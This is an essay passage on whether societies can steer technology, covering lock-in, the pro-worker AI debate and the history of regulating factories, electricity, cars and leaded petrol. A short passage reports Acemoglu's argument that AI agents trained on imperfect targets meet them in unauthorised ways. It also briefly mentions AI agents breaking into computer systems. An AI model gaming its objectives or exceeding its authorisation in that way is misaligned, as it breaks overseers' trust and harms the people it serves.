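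At first, R customers buy A and S customers buy B, so the lead moves up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. When A leads by 4, its extra adopters are worth 2, which cancels S customers' preference for B. Once A leads by more than 4, S customers buy A as well, and nobody buys B again. The reverse happens if B gets that far ahead. If customers who are indifferent stay with their group's favourite, one technology wins the whole market after only 25 customers on average.

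A government that preferred B could pay people to choose it. The price depends on when it acts:

| A's lead | Cost of turning the next S customer to B | Cost of turning the next R customer to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 |

At a lead of 20, A's extra adopters make it worth 10 more to each new customer. An S customer prefers the rival by 2, so the government has to pay 8 to change that customer's choice. An R customer prefers A by 2, so the government has to pay 12. At a lead of 5, paying one customer to choose the rival reopens the contest, at an average cost of 2.5. At a lead of 20, the government has to pay 16 customers in a row, which costs about 100, or 40 times as much.

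Lock-in does little harm in this example because A is no worse than B, but in another of Arthur's examples it does real harm, and chance plays no part. All customers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first customer and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first customer picks A, and so does everyone afterwards. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have matched what A offers after 30 adopters and been better from then on, but nobody wants to adopt it early and get less than A would give them. AI tools that are useful immediately have the same advantage over tools that need years of development.

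Arthur also found that lock-in becomes more likely when customers try to predict which technology will win, because they then choose that one. Dean Ball described an intuition that control by AI is inevitable. This belief could lead investors and engineers to act in the same way, even if it was mistaken at first.

### Was the keyboard a mistake?

Arthur proved that inferior technologies can win, but historians have to establish how often they do. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. IIASA, the Austrian institute where Arthur did his early work on the subject, gives the usual account that the layout dominates the market despite being inefficient, much as VHS video recorders beat the technically better Beta format. The economist Paul David made the example famous in 1985. He cited wartime US Navy tests in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout soon became fast enough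 to repay the cost of retraining.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence and found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists badly, and that Dvorak had been the Navy's own expert on such studies at the time. In a more careful test for the American government in 1956, ten typists needed about 25 days of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. When a QWERTY group then also received extra training, it improved faster than the Dvorak group. In video, early VHS tapes ran for two hours and early Beta tapes for one, which mattered to anyone who wanted to record a film.

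Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a choice that looks bad in hindsight is a market failure only if people could have known of a better alternative at the time and switching would have been worth the cost. They added that in such cases somebody can usually make money by arranging the switch, for instance by selling the better product cheaply to its first customers.

"The Fable of the Keys" is persuasive about keyboards, and the case for lock-in is weaker without its best-known example. But the paper's argument about profit holds only if the owner of the better technology can collect the benefits. No carmaker could charge the public for cleaner air, which is why fuel prices made such a difference in the study by Aghion and colleagues. Much of the benefit of safer AI would likewise go to people who never buy it.

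### Understood and still changeable

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time people know them. This problem for policymakers is called the Collingridge dilemma. Dario Amodei's view that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 is an example of the first half of the dilemma.

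Thomas Hughes's work on momentum concerns how early choices affect later inventions. He thought a technology's momentum comes from its engineers' skills and careers as well as its equipment. One of his cases was the German chemical industry, which learned before and during the First World War to make ammonia from gases at very high pressure. After the war it had less work for its experts and factories, so it applied the same methods to making wood alcohol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without help. In 1933 the chemical company IG Farben accepted a price guarantee from the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel that no blockade could cut off. Nobody had planned this in 1913, but at each step the firm looked for new uses for the expertise and equipment it already had.

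Hughes didn't think momentum was irresistible. American carmakers had decades of experience and factories devoted to large cars, and they still shifted to smaller ones after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when fuel prices and regulations changed together.

People can understand a technology while they can still change it if they learn about it faster than they come to depend on it. Small trials help if the harm appears on a small scale. Designs with separable parts also help. In the 1970s, American regulators cut pollution by requiring cleaner car exhausts, which meant new fuel but no new roads. Equipment that wears out gives people another chance to choose. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

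Some effects of AI never appear in a small trial. If one hospital tries an AI system for reading scans, its doctors can count the errors, but they can't find out what would happen to radiologists' pay if every hospital bought one. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the economist Joshua Gans's argument that slowing AI makes little sense where only real deployment can reveal such harms, because delay also postpones learning about them. He makes an exception for deployments that people can't reverse, because learning about a harm is much less useful when it's too late to act on it.

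That exception applies to much of AI, where the time left to change course depends less on the technology's age than on what its users have dismantled. A company can replace a model overnight if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall one after letting the public download its files. A firm can cancel its subscription to an AI service in a day, but may need years to rebuild the department it closed when it subscribed.

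### Automating work or assisting it

Acemoglu and his colleague Simon Johnson have made the main attempt to apply this economics to AI. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argued that technology has increased inequality largely because of choices by companies and powerful people. Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* summarises their evidence. Electrified factories created new work for engineers, managers and machine operators, and the gains reached most workers once unions were strong. Later, countries where workers had more power made different choices about technology, and their companies still competed successfully abroad. This is evidence against the common claim by businesses that competition forces them to automate.

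Acemoglu and Johnson worry about what they call "so-so automation", in which a machine replaces a worker without doing the job much better. Their example is a self-checkout till that doesn't work well. Taxes can make so-so automation profitable. In 2020 Acemoglu and two other economists estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose that, before tax, a job costs $100 with a worker and $110 with software. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the worker costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the employer buys the software even though it uses more resources.

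Gans answered that AI was already making some programmers up to 50% more productive, and that companies mostly adopt it where the gains are large enough to justify reorganising their work. He also saw no sign that employers were being short-sighted. Demand for radiologists had grown since 2016, although some AI experts had wanted to stop training them. Later events have supported Gans on productivity, because it is hard to call a system so-so if it can do research. But highly productive automation can still reduce demand for labour, and by more than a bad checkout till does.

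*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) applies this argument to policy. It defines pro-worker technologies as ones that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. To illustrate, it imagines two tools for aircraft maintenance. The Automator would use cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through a repair, until robots could take over. The Assistant would recommend tests to a trained mechanic, complete the paperwork and generate practice cases, as a flight simulator does for pilots. Both might keep aircraft flying, but only the Assistant would make the mechanic's expertise more valuable.

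The market-size effect helps explain why a developer might prefer the Automator. The United States had 161,000 such mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, so their wages total roughly $13 billion a year. A tool that replaced most of them could earn its developer a share of most of that sum, while one that made each mechanic 10% more productive would save about $1.3 billion, or more if it also prevented expensive delays.

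Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that are better than humans at everything. In an October paper reported in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), Acemoglu blamed the business models of the big developers too, who earn money from corporate software and advertising. He thinks the most important remedy is a change of perspective, "not a silver bullet policy".

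Acemoglu and colleagues argue that assistive tools have a technical advantage over automatic systems. An automatic system has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its errors, whereas an assistive tool such as a stethoscope is useful even though it doesn't diagnose anything. This is a good reason to prefer assistants while AI remains unreliable, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable, which developers are working hard to achieve.

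A better long-term argument is that designers could make AI that suits collaboration if they tried. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, propose "white box agents" that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can intervene halfway. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI had learned to produce finished programs with no code that a programmer could read. They think programmers would have experienced such AI as a replacement. AI can work alongside programmers partly because millions of them had published every step of their work, for reasons unrelated to AI, while law and medicine have no such public record.

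This looks like one of Arthur's small historical events, and it suggests that a government could pay for better records. But Unger and Narayanan point out that companies are already collecting step-by-step records of office work to automate it. Better records would help both kinds of developer, so funding them would not determine which kind wins.

### Can governments pick the better direction?

Gans's main objection to the 2026 proposal is that nobody can tell which technologies are pro-worker. Gans sees a contradiction in the definition. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill may make that skill less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such "expertise-leveling" tools have mixed effects, and say that only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker. Gans replies that schools also level expertise. Teaching everyone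 to read reduced what scribes could charge, but nobody calls universal education anti-worker.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy and can't be determined from the tool alone. Fertiliser automates nothing, but it reduced the demand for farm workers because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines automated part of a bank clerk's job, but they encouraged banks to open more branches, which needed clerks. The iPhone didn't imitate a clerk, but it reduced the number of clerks by making branches unnecessary.

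Acemoglu's own theory supports this objection. In the 2002 model, a machine that makes skilled workers more productive raises their relative pay only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If it is below 1, the price of what they produce falls so far that their relative pay falls too. An official would therefore need to know both what the machine does and how customers will respond to the lower price.

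Tadepalli divides the nine policies in the 2026 proposal into two groups. Some try to change the technology through public purchasing, research grants and prizes, and he thinks these fail because no one can certify a tool as pro-worker. Others change incentives, for example by taxing labour and software more equally or giving workers a say in how employers use AI. He finds these coherent but calls them redistribution. The car study suggests that the two groups overlap, because a fuel tax also redistributes money and it changed what engineers invented. Taxing labour and software more equally would probably also change what gets invented, and no official would have to judge whether a particular tool is pro-worker.

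Millions of business decisions, rather than a plan designed in Washington, shaped how cars affected jobs, but those decisions all responded to the same fuel prices. This also answers *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which objects that such decisions shape a technology's effects on jobs and no Washington plan does.

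In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask whether it is better to steer technology towards workers or to let it develop and share out the proceeds. If governments could redistribute income at no cost, they should encourage whatever produces most, but redistribution has costs and political limits. Suppose one technology would add $100 to its owners' income, and another would add $80 to workers' wages. If 10% of any transfer is lost, workers could receive up to $90 from the first technology, so it is the better choice. If 30% is lost, they could receive only $70, and the government should favour the second.

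Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering grow at first as progress makes labour less valuable. Past a certain point they shrink, because hardly any technology can restore wages, and governments should rely on redistribution instead. The case for pro-worker AI could therefore hold for a decade and then stop holding. Anyone who expects AI to outperform humans at nearly all work soon should care more about who owns it than about whether it is built to assist workers such as mechanics.

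The dispute broadened in the autumn. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects seven questions that Acemoglu had posted on Twitter, with Gans's reply to each. Acemoglu first asked whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", and he suspects the latter. He argues that AI companies train agents to meet targets that can't fully specify what people want, so the agents meet them in unauthorised ways, and will malfunction more as people demand more of them. Gans agreed that a human always chooses the objective, but saw no need to pick one danger, since a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. AI safety researchers have worried about that combination for years.

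They differ more about the remedy. Acemoglu wants to confine the use of AI to safe areas, rather like a pathogen in a laboratory. Gans objects that this would let only a privileged few experiment, and that it would have prevented most people's present uses of AI. He would rather correct harms as they appear, and is optimistic because societies have "managed to learn to live with" people and all their distortions.

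The comparison with people is less reassuring than Gans suggests. One dishonest accountant can ruin a firm, but a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy at once. Given his exception for irreversible deployments, his argument supports experiments with tutoring software, which a school can stop using, and counts against releasing an agent that could do permanent damage before anyone noticed. Acemoglu's walls make the most sense around such agents and would be wasteful around much else.

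Acemoglu then asked how anyone can say that AI will transform jobs, science and politics and also leave its direction to experts. He listed the reasons people give: voters are polarised, AI is too complicated for most of them, competition disciplines the companies, and today's AI leaders are enlightened. He found much of this unconvincing, and noted that big decisions sometimes bring a divided society together. Gans had already conceded part of the point in his first reply, where he wrote that staff in AI companies impose their own judgement on their models, and through them on everyone else, sometimes without the public noticing. He mentioned the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its AI without a public convention. Both economists therefore believe that people steer AI. But even if a vote establishes what the public wants from AI, people may still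 not know which design will provide it.

Governments have before steered technology effectively but in the wrong direction. In 2001 Britain began to base its annual car tax on carbon dioxide emissions, which favoured diesel engines. Diesel's share of new cars rose from about one in seven to about half in little more than a decade. But diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars. These gases damage people's lungs, and cities later charged drivers to bring older diesels in.

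Officials do better when they can measure a harm and leave the remedy open. To tax fuel, they need to know that burning it does damage, but not whether electric, hybrid or hydrogen cars will replace today's cars. Some harms from AI can be treated the same way. For example, a court could make developers pay when their AI agents break into computer systems. There is no similar measure of whether an AI tool is good for workers, but governments can still remove incentives that favour automation for no good reason, and preserve alternatives until there is more evidence. A school authority could keep its teachers and buy AI tutors on condition that it could replace the supplier within a year. It would then not need to know in advance how the tutors will affect teachers' pay.

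## How societies governed industrialisation, electricity and the car

The steering argument's second premise is that societies have deliberately changed the course of powerful technologies before. Industrialisation, electricity and the car are fair tests of this premise, because each did serious harm as it spread through most of the economy. Ben Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI replaces human labour in most kinds of work, its closest precedents will be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. The history can also be used to measure institutional lag, the time between the appearance of a harm and an effective collective response to it.

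### Rising output and slow wages

Britain's cotton industry moved from cottages into mills in the late eighteenth century. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%.

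Allen thinks the delay in pay rises was part of how the economy grew. New machinery made capital more profitable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%. Owners reinvested much of this money, but they needed decades to build up the equipment the new methods required. Pay began to rise along with output only after that. If Allen is right, a government that taxed profits heavily in 1810 to help workers might have made them wait longer for higher pay.

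Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's method should have given 39% for output, and that newer data give 38%. The 12% for wages comes from a series by Charles Feinstein, and using Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. Their series shows a rise of 35%, and one by Gregory Clark shows 46.5%. Wages therefore lagged behind output on three of the four series. Allen had replied to an earlier version of Clark's work that it also shows a pause in wage growth. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021), he again described average wages as flat from 1770 to 1840.

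Crafts's more important objection is that workers' share of national income did not fall. By 1840 a mill worker's pay could buy much more cotton cloth than before, but she spent most of it on food and rent. To find out how Britain divided its income, Crafts compared pay with the prices of everything the country produced. He found that workers' share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 59% in 1840, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that economists who want a precedent for machines cutting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

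The two accounts have different implications for whether people could steer industrialisation. Allen treats the price of food as incidental, whereas in Crafts's figures workers lost ground mainly because the things they bought did not get cheaper as quickly as the things they made. Parliament could have narrowed that gap, since its Corn Laws kept bread expensive by taxing imported grain from 1815 to 1846.

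Averages show little about the people whom machines replaced. Crafts reports that Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780, 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Mechanical spinning gave them cheap yarn and raised their weekly pay from 75 pence to 276 pence by 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay was back at 75 pence. People also died younger in cities. A table in the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* puts life expectancy at birth in large towns at 32.5 years in the 1810s and only 33 in the 1860s, after half a century of growth. In the countryside it rose from about 43 to more than 46.

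### Factory laws before and after inspectors

Parliament acted early on one harm, the treatment of children in mills. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* estimates that cotton mills employed 20,000 apprentices in 1800. Many were orphans under ten whom Poor Law officials had sent far from home. An Act of 1802, sponsored by the mill owner Sir Robert Peel, barred apprentices from working at night or for more than 12 hours a day.

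The Act relied on local visitors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, who were often acquaintances of the owner. The visitors rarely reported, as Innes notes in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Peel was one of the few who kept doing so. Further Acts in 1819 and 1831 limited the hours of other young workers in cotton mills, but again Parliament provided no means of enforcement.

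The Factory Act of 1833 limited children aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours of work a week and required two hours of schooling a day. It also created four salaried inspectors. The Act of 1802 had given the government legal power but no reliable information and nobody to enforce the rules. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* acknowledges that four men could not police 4,000 mills and that owners widely evaded the law. The inspectors still made a difference, because they answered to the Home Office and did not need the goodwill of local owners. They could summon witnesses and hear cases themselves, according to the text of the law in Education in the UK's *1833 Factories Act*. Their regular reports showed Parliament which rules owners were evading and how, and Parliament used this evidence when it rewrote the law in 1844.

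Inspection also helped protect factory owners who kept to legal hours from losing business to those who did not. This gave manufacturers good reason to want it, and according to the Peel Web, a history site, the idea came from manufacturers who gave evidence to a royal commission.

Historians disagree about how much the law did to reduce child labour. *Quotation of the Day…* (DBx, 2024), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, attributes the decline to rising prosperity. It quotes the economic historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who found that child employment peaked in the 1830s, before the first law they consider enforceable. Parliament passed that law in 1847, limiting women and teenagers to ten hours a day.

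*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) tested whether child labour declined early. The paper searched the 1851 census for children named in the records of two large cotton firms and found that the census had missed a third of them. Inspectors' figures had suggested that the number of children under 13 in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. The paper estimates that there were still at least 58,000 in 1851, so neither law nor prosperity had yet removed children from the mills.

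But under the Act of 1844, a child aged 8 to 12 normally worked no more than six and a half hours a day and spent three hours at school. In a mill that obeyed the law, a ten-year-old in 1851 worked little more than half the 12 hours a day that Parliament had allowed in 1819.

Wages are a harder case for the steering view. In a lecture that became Le Grand Continent's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), Daron Acemoglu attributed the improvement in pay from the late 1840s to union recognition and to new technology that began to create tasks for workers as well as remove them. He pointed out that employers had previously been able to have workers jailed for leaving to find better jobs. But British unions gained secure legal status only in 1871, and workers could still be jailed for breaking a contract until 1875. Pay had been rising for about 25 years by then, which fits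 Allen's explanation better.

### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturers saw a large gain in productivity only in the 1920s. Paul David, the economist behind the keyboard example, explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

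A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners put the machines that needed the most power nearest the engine, built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and ran the whole system even when only a few machines were in use. The first owners to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

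The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then occupy a single, lightly built storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest, and cranes could move overhead where the shafts had been. But the owner needed a new building, and the old one often had years of use left. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design these factories. David found that electrification gathered real momentum only after 1914–17, when regional power companies under state regulation cut their prices substantially.

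Steam had been slower still. Crafts estimates that it added only 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and that its effect peaked nearly a century after James Watt's patent of 1769. Delays like these give a society time to learn about a technology before most people depend on it. How much time societies have with AI depends on how quickly businesses adopt it.

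Nobody planned the 40-year delay, and some of its causes, such as the working life of a building, had nothing to do with public choice. Politics had more influence over who shared the gains. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account of electrified factories, most workers gained only once unions were strong. Acemoglu adds in his lecture that wage inequality fell in Sweden during part of the period when it rose sharply in the United States, although both countries had much the same technology. The comparison shows that technology alone did not determine wages, but it does not prove that institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

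### Who got connected

Governments had two different problems with electricity supply: wires that killed people, and homes that had no wires at all.

In the 1880s New York's streets were full of overhead cables, some carrying enough current to kill. An 1884 state law ordered companies to put them underground, but the companies stalled. In October 1889 a repairman named John Feeks died on a tangle of wires above the street, in front of a large lunchtime crowd. His public death made it politically possible to enforce the law, and within months city workers were cutting down the poles.

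Access took longer. Running rival companies' wires down the same street is wasteful, so one supplier usually ends up with a monopoly and can overcharge. From 1907, American states set up commissions that gave companies protected territories and controlled their prices in return. Like the mill owners who proposed inspectors, some industry leaders, including Samuel Insull of Chicago, had asked for state regulation. They did so partly because they feared that cities would take over their businesses.

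Regulated companies had little interest in farms, where a mile of line might serve three customers. In a 1925 survey for the state of Pennsylvania, the engineer Morris Cooke called for extending power to the countryside. Ten years later only about one American farm in ten had electricity, compared with more than eight in ten homes in towns. President Franklin Roosevelt then created the Rural Electrification Administration, with Cooke in charge. Farmers formed cooperatives, which borrowed from the agency at low interest and built their own lines. Some private companies responded by running "spite lines" to the most profitable farms before a cooperative could reach them. About a third of farms had power by 1940, and more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s.

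This is a clear case of steering. Generators and motors already existed, but companies had left most farms without power for decades. Rural electrification would probably have come eventually as costs fell, but the loans brought it sooner and gave farmers ownership of the lines.

### Did the 1966 law make American roads safer?

Americans had about nine million motor vehicles in 1920, and many city residents saw them as a menace. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and manufacturers organised against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. For the next four decades officials concentrated on drivers and roads, through licences, traffic lights and better highways, and left the design of cars to their makers.

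That changed after the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let federal officials set standards for new cars. From 1968 they required seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash and other protective features.

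The US road death rate fell 80% between 1966 and 2011, from 5.5 to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. But it had already fallen from about 24 in 1921. The average decline was 3.2% a year in the 45 years before the 1966 law and 3.5% a year in the 45 years after it. If the earlier trend would have continued anyway, the law and everything else that changed after 1966 saved only about 5,000 lives in 2011. If the rate would have stayed at 5.5, they saved about 130,000.

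Neither assumption is very plausible. The rate had risen from 4.9 to 5.5 in the five years before the law, so the old trend may already have ended. But roads and emergency medicine would have kept improving without the law. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drove safer cars less carefully, cancelling the benefit and putting pedestrians at greater risk.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing people in the same crash, such as a driver with a seat belt and a passenger without one. Charles Kahane of the federal road safety agency used such comparisons in a 2015 report, which estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than half of them. This is strong evidence that the equipment works, but it does not isolate the effect of the 1966 Act. Carmakers had begun fitting some of the equipment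 before the Act, and only about one driver in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s. Most people began to wear belts after states required them to, starting with New York in 1984.

Cars also poisoned people, because oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned at a government conference the following year that exhaust would spread lead through the cities. Officials allowed sales to continue because nobody had proved harm to the public. The United States began to restrict leaded petrol in 1973, partly because lead ruins the devices that clean car exhausts.

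### How long the remedies took

The table measures each lag from the year a government first recognised the harm, through a law, an official report or a conference. People had usually been suffering for some time by then, so the true delays are longer.

| Harm | First wide use | Harm recognised | First effective remedy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in mills, Britain | 1780s–1790s | 1802 | 1833, inspectors | 31 years |
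| Lethal overhead wires, New York | 1880s | 1884 | 1889, city removes them | 5 years |
| Farms without electricity, United States | about 1920, in towns | 1925 | 1935, federal loans | 10 years |
| Deaths in car crashes, United States | about 1920 | 1924 | 1966, vehicle standards | 42 years |
| Lead in petrol, United States | 1930s | 1925 | 1973, federal limits | 48 years |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. The first lag is 45 years if the factory laws became effective only in 1847, and the fourth is much shorter if traffic lights and driving licences count as an effective remedy for crashes.

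In every case the remedy came after people had been harmed, usually long after. Ignorance explains less of the delay than one would expect from the Collingridge dilemma. Henderson warned about lead before most petrol contained it, and New York ordered companies to bury their wires before most homes had electricity. Governments often knew enough to act but did not, because the people who would pay for the remedy were better organised than the people who would benefit.

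The lag shortened when that balance changed. Mill workers and reformers built a Ten-Hour Movement with allies in Parliament, and farmers formed cooperatives. In Cincinnati, organising worked equally well against regulation. Enforcement mattered as much as legislation, since mill owners ignored three Factory Acts and New York's power companies ignored the law on wires.

Governments also had much more influence over how people used these technologies, and who gained, than over whether they arrived. When English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, Parliament sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Britain did hold back self-propelled road vehicles with an Act of 1865 that limited them to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Engineers in Germany and France developed the car instead, and Britain raised the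 limit in 1896.

However, this comparison is biased, because a list of technologies famous for transforming the world, such as industrialisation, electricity and the car, would hardly include one that governments stopped. The weapons and chemicals that states have restricted by treaty are a better test of whether anyone can prevent a technology from spreading.

### Why the same history supports opposite forecasts

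An optimist can read this record as a series of successes. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that 200 years of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment, and every harm in the table eventually drew a response. A pessimist can reply that waiting 30 or 40 years for a response would be disastrous with a technology that changes every few months.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI often come down to such differences over history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, a transformationalist, believes that each technology eventually levels off but a better one takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. Both can fit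 their curves to the past, because an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one until it starts to flatten.

Neither method has a good record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal output and concluded that the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

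Fisher and Severini share the worry that a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling, because it gives companies and states a reason to race. A more modest view of what history can predict would leave governments more room to act.

The suggestion that the central questions may never have full answers goes too far. One of those questions is whether machines can be intelligent, and a system that can do research has settled most of that in practice, whatever philosophers decide to call it. The argument is more convincing for questions about society. No benchmark can establish whether legislatures will respond to AI as slowly as they did to cars, and people have to judge which precedents are most relevant.

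### Could anyone in 1780 have steered the long run?

The successes described so far were all partial and fairly local. Garfinkel (2018) considered a harder case in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk for people who want to influence the distant future. He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted to guide industrialisation so that people today would still benefit in ways he could have predicted. He doubted that this man could have done much.

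He argues that importance differs from leverage. People have long-run leverage only over something that could go either way, that will last once it is settled, and whose good or bad effects they can foresee. Steam power was enormously important, but it is hard to name a decision about steam in 1780 that meets all three conditions. One of its most lasting effects may be the carbon dioxide from burning coal, and no scientist calculated how much that might warm the planet until 1896.

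A better candidate is Thomas Jefferson's 1784 proposal that Congress ban slavery after 1800 in all the new states to be formed in the American west. The clause failed by a single state's vote, because a delegate from New Jersey was ill. Nine years later Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton. Acemoglu's lecture describes how planters then made fortunes supplying British mills, while slaveholders moved large numbers of enslaved people further south, where conditions were worse for most of them. Jefferson's ban would have covered much of that land, although Congress might have failed to enforce it. The vote could have gone either way, its effects would have lasted for generations, and the ban's supporters knew which outcome was better without having to foresee the cotton gin.

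Garfinkel may be right that hardly anyone in 1780 could have steered industrial technology towards a better world today, but some people could influence the institutions that would determine who gained from it. This is a reason to settle basic questions about rights and ownership before a technology makes the answers matter more. Garfinkel's standard is also far more demanding than the steering argument needs, since a factory inspector in 1840 could shorten a child's working day without knowing anything about the twenty-first century.

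Garfinkel thought work on AI safety and governance was more promising than most alternatives, partly because fewer than a hundred people were then doing it with a long-term focus. But he doubted that anyone would soon make a truly irreversible decision about AI, even if progress was rapid.

### When a harm cannot be repaired

Responding to harm after it occurs works fairly well if the damage stops when its cause is removed. Suppose a new product brings benefits worth 10 a year, with a 10% chance that it also does damage worth 40 a year. If it does, the government needs ten years to discover the damage and withdraw the product. Over those ten years, the expected damage is 10% of 400, or 40, while the benefits are worth 100, so it makes sense to sell the product and watch for harm.

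If the damage continues for 50 years after the product is gone, the expected damage rises to 10% of 2,400, or 240. Ten years of testing before sale would mean losing 100 in benefits, but would be worth it if the tests could find the problem.

Leaded petrol was a case of this kind. After the United States restricted it, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. That protected children born later, but doctors could not undo the brain damage in people who had already grown up breathing it. The 48-year lag therefore did much more harm than a similar delay in connecting farms, whose owners got the full benefit of electricity once it arrived.

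When harms are irreversible, people have to act on warnings before they have proof. In 1925 American officials let companies sell leaded petrol until someone could show that it hurt the public. They could instead have required the companies to show that it was safe. Since 1938 American law has required manufacturers to provide evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress introduced that requirement a year after a liquid drug containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children.

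Such a rule also delays good products, and it can miss effects that appear only when millions of people use something. Congress passed it only after a disaster in 1937. The deaths were few enough, and their cause clear enough, for Congress to protect everyone else. A legislature might not get the same chance with an AI system capable of irreversible damage on a large scale.

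## Technologies that were restrained, and why it held or failed

Governments and scientists have sometimes tried to stop a technology from spreading. Historians know enough to compare six of these attempts, which targeted nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, early genetic engineering, heritable gene editing and strong encryption. The ozone treaty came close to complete success, while American controls on encryption had largely collapsed by 2000.

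### Nuclear weapons

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, up from four, and feared that a president in the 1970s could face 15, 20 or even 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). A month earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a secret study that named eight countries likely to acquire them, according to *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk. Of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa built a bomb, while Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states today in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

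Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers give the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 the main credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament. Robichaud thinks the early treaty was "more signal than barrier", since France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out. In his account, it gained force after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without the bomb, exporters agreed to sell sensitive equipment only under inspection, and countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. Most governments decided against a bomb because these measures made it riskier and more difficult to acquire, and less valuable to have.

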